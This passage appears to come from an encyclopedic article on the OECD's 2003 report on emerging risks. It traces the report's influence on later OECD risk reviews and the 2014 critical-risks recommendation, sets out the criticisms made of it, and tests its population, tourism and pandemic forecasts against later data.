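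Officials from Denmark, France, Italy, Japan, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States sat on the project's steering group. Participating countries proposed their own topics. In the first phase, OECD staff described the problem and prepared a self-assessment questionnaire for the government. In the second, a team of experts carried out a full review if the country wanted one.

Norway's Justice Ministry proposed information security as its topic, to help a new co-ordination council, which led to the OECD's *Norway Information Security* (2006). The OECD's *Denmark Assessing Societal Risks and Vulnerabilities* (2006) examined risk assessment itself. Norway also had the first full review, in which the OECD (2006) identified good practice and areas for improvement, but noted important limits to what governments can achieve in information security. The OECD (2009) then reviewed Japan's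 policies on floods and earthquakes. Later peer reviews covered Italy, France and Mexico, according to evidence the OECD gave in Britain.

Japan's first-phase study shows how flood defences can create new risks. Defences built after a 1959 typhoon killed more than 5,000 people greatly reduced deaths. But they also encouraged building on flood plains, and people who rarely see a small flood may stop preparing for a large one. If a dyke cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 5% to 1% while the property behind it grows tenfold in value, the expected loss doubles. By a 1985 estimate, almost half of Japan's population lived in flood-prone areas. The study ended with open questions and questionnaires for national and local officials, so it is better evidence that problems were identified than that policy changed.

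Changes are better documented for the Seine. In 2014 the OECD reviewed flood prevention around Paris and made 14 recommendations. It later found progress on ten, according to PreventionWeb's *Further improvements needed to manage major flood risk in Paris and Seine*. Most of the progress was in understanding vulnerabilities and building a culture of prevention. Responsibilities were still fragmented, long-term funding was unclear, and urban planning had not adapted enough.

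The review was not the only reason action improved. It improved particularly after the Seine flooded in May and June 2016, killing two people, forcing 17,500 from their homes and causing more than EUR 1 billion of damage. The OECD estimates that a repeat of the 1910 flood could be much worse, affecting up to 5 million people and costing up to EUR 30 billion.

*Innovation in Country Risk Management* (2009), a comparative OECD study from the same project, covered Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and Singapore (not an OECD member). All six had adopted an "all-hazards" framework, a single policy for natural disasters, accidents and terrorism, which is close to what the 2003 report had recommended. Barrie Stevens and Pierre-Alain Schieb, two leading figures in the 2003 report, helped collect the information. But the study attributed the governments' more active approach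 to rising losses and more varied hazards. It is therefore much stronger evidence that governments moved in the direction the OECD had advised than that they did so because of the advice.

### Later OECD policy

In 2011 the IFP published *Future Global Shocks*. Marien's review, *OECD, Future Global Shocks*, describes the book as the follow-up to a decade of OECD research on risk management. The book defined a global shock as a sudden event with severely disruptive consequences on at least two continents. Four of its five driving forces (mobility, interdependence, concentration and urbanisation) had appeared in the 2003 report. The fifth was herd behaviour in organisations, where people stop questioning shared assumptions.

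Marien's review discusses four of the book's cases: pandemics, financial crises, cyber risks and geomagnetic storms. Geomagnetic storms occur when eruptions on the Sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and they can disable power grids. The most severe on record disrupted telegraph networks in 1859, and a repeat would cost several trillion dollars by some estimates. The book also recommended mapping how complex systems connect, then testing models of them against unlikely events. This was more practical than the 2003 advice to take interactions into account, although the IFP acknowledged that such maps and models were rarely available.

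The OECD's governing council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* on 6 May 2014. It is not legally binding, but unlike the 2003 report, it states the agreed policy of the member countries. Its preamble refers to the earlier "Agenda for Action" and describes *Future Global Shocks* as taking it "a step further".

The council also asked governments to designate an authority to co-ordinate resources in an emergency, agree on compensation rules in advance where feasible, and disclose what the state might have to pay after a disaster. It defined critical risks as the most strategically significant ones, judged by their likelihood and the national importance of the disruption. These include organised crime, which the 2003 report had not covered. The council classed pandemics as gradual in onset, although *Future Global Shocks* had treated them as sudden.

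The OECD's High Level Risk Forum, which has brought together officials, company risk managers and researchers since 2011, may have grown out of the 2003 report's proposal for a forum for emergency managers. The two are similar, but the 2014 preamble does not trace the forum to that proposal. The OECD's *Preventing the Flooding of the Seine in the Paris – Ile de France Region* places the 2014 Seine recommendations under this forum, so the review belongs to a later stage of OECD work than the IFP project.

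The OECD's latest implementation report, *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, drew on a survey of 34 countries and found that governments had used the 2014 recommendation to design strategies, review laws and reorganise institutions. Publishing a national register of risks was exceptional in 2016 and is now common. The survey documents the influence of the 2014 recommendation on governments, so any influence of the 2003 report through that recommendation is indirect.

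Several weaknesses that the OECD identified in 2003 remain. It warned then that governments learned too little from disasters, and most of the countries surveyed still have no permanent process for learning from them. Covid-19 exposed a failure to use risk assessments when deciding what preparations to pay for. International co-operation is among the least developed and least practised parts of crisis management. The OECD found that in some areas fewer countries now meet the recommendation than before.

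In January 2026 the OECD consulted the public on a revised recommendation that included more material on supplies of essential goods and on unforeseen crises.

### Reception and criticism

The OECD, which published the report, called it "groundbreaking" in a booklet. *The OECD report on Emerging Risks* (2011), a page in the scholarly magazine Limn, links to the text without commentary.

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn, who had co-written the 1988 paper on the social amplification of risk that the OECD drew on, engaged with the report more closely. But in *Emerging Risks* (2014), he credits the OECD with defining emerging risks as new or future threats about which people know little or nothing. The OECD had defined them by its time horizon and included old risks that were changing. Renn's attribution may stem from the report's recommendation of reversible decisions, which associated emerging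 risks with high uncertainty. Worsening floods on a well-studied river, for example, fit the OECD's definition but not the one Renn attributes to it.

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an organisation that develops advice on managing risk, uses a definition closer to the OECD's, covering both new risks and familiar ones in new conditions. Renn's account of the IRGC's procedure also fills a gap in the 2003 report, which recommended that governments detect changes early but gave little guidance on how. The IRGC scans for threats, builds scenarios, chooses a strategy, carries it out and reviews the result. Its strategies range from precaution to monitoring without acting.

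Renn also gives 79,000 deaths a year and 200 million people affected as figures for "the last decade". They match the OECD's figures for the 1990s, which were more than a decade out of date by 2014.

The report's definition of systemic risk is arguably too broad to help officials set priorities. It covers almost every large disaster, since most of them damage a hospital, a road or a power line. The best defence is that the OECD wanted to compare risks that separate ministries handled, and a short list would have preserved the divisions it was criticising. The 2014 test of national significance keeps most of the breadth but adds a basis for ranking risks. Marien praised *Future Global Shocks*, which has a narrower scope, as "distinctive and important" but objected that its focus on a few cases neglected others, such as huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear explosions.

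Finance specialists usually use "systemic risk" to mean contagion, as when one bank's failure brings down others. The report's definition also includes a fire that destroys a region's only hospital, so the term is easy to misread. *Future Global Shocks* put more weight on spread, and its definition covers a banking crisis on two continents but not the hospital fire.

The most damaging criticism is that the report excluded finance, five years before the 2008 crisis. Because the exclusion was explicit, the crisis did not disprove a forecast. The exclusion can also be defended on the grounds that central banks and financial regulators already studied market stability. But the report's own ideas about concentration and interdependence applied to banks, and the head of risk management at the Australian bank ANZ sat on its steering group. *Future Global Shocks* later observed that financial crises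 had become more frequent and severe well before 2008, with examples including Mexico, South-East Asia, Russia, Turkey and Argentina, and most of that evidence was available in 2002.

The omission also weakened the advice on disasters. The OECD suggested that insurers could pass some of their largest losses to capital markets, and recognised that links between those markets could turn the losses into a global problem. It did not examine what would happen if the markets failed when a disaster struck. The OECD changed its approach quickly after the crisis. Jack Radisch, who wrote the 2009 comparative study, called the turmoil "a telling example" of why governments should co-ordinate risk management, according to StrategicRisk's *Advocates use of country risk managers*.

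### Three expectations against the record

The projection of 9.3 billion people in 2050 has held up well so far. The United Nations still gave that figure in its 2010 revision, which Renn cites, and gave about 9.7 billion in its 2024 revision, about 4% more. The difference is too small to weaken the report's argument about growing exposure.

The forecast of 1.6 billion international tourist arrivals in 2020 was nearly on course through 2019. Steady growth from 563 million in 1995 to the forecast figure would have meant about 1.53 billion arrivals in 2019, and the UN's tourism agency recorded roughly 1.5 billion. Covid-19 then cut arrivals to around 400 million in 2020, a quarter of the forecast. Because the forecast projected a trend, it could not account for the kind of shock that the rest of the report was about.

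The report also cited an estimate that an influenza pandemic would kill 280,000 to 650,000 people in industrialised countries in less than two years. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, including deaths from its indirect effects. High-income countries accounted for 15% of these, or about 2.2 million, more than three times the top of the report's range. The comparison cannot show that the influenza estimate was wrong, because the coronavirus spreads differently from influenza and affects age groups differently, and the high-income countries are not exactly the group the estimate covered. But a government that had prepared for 650,000 deaths as the worst case would have prepared for too few.
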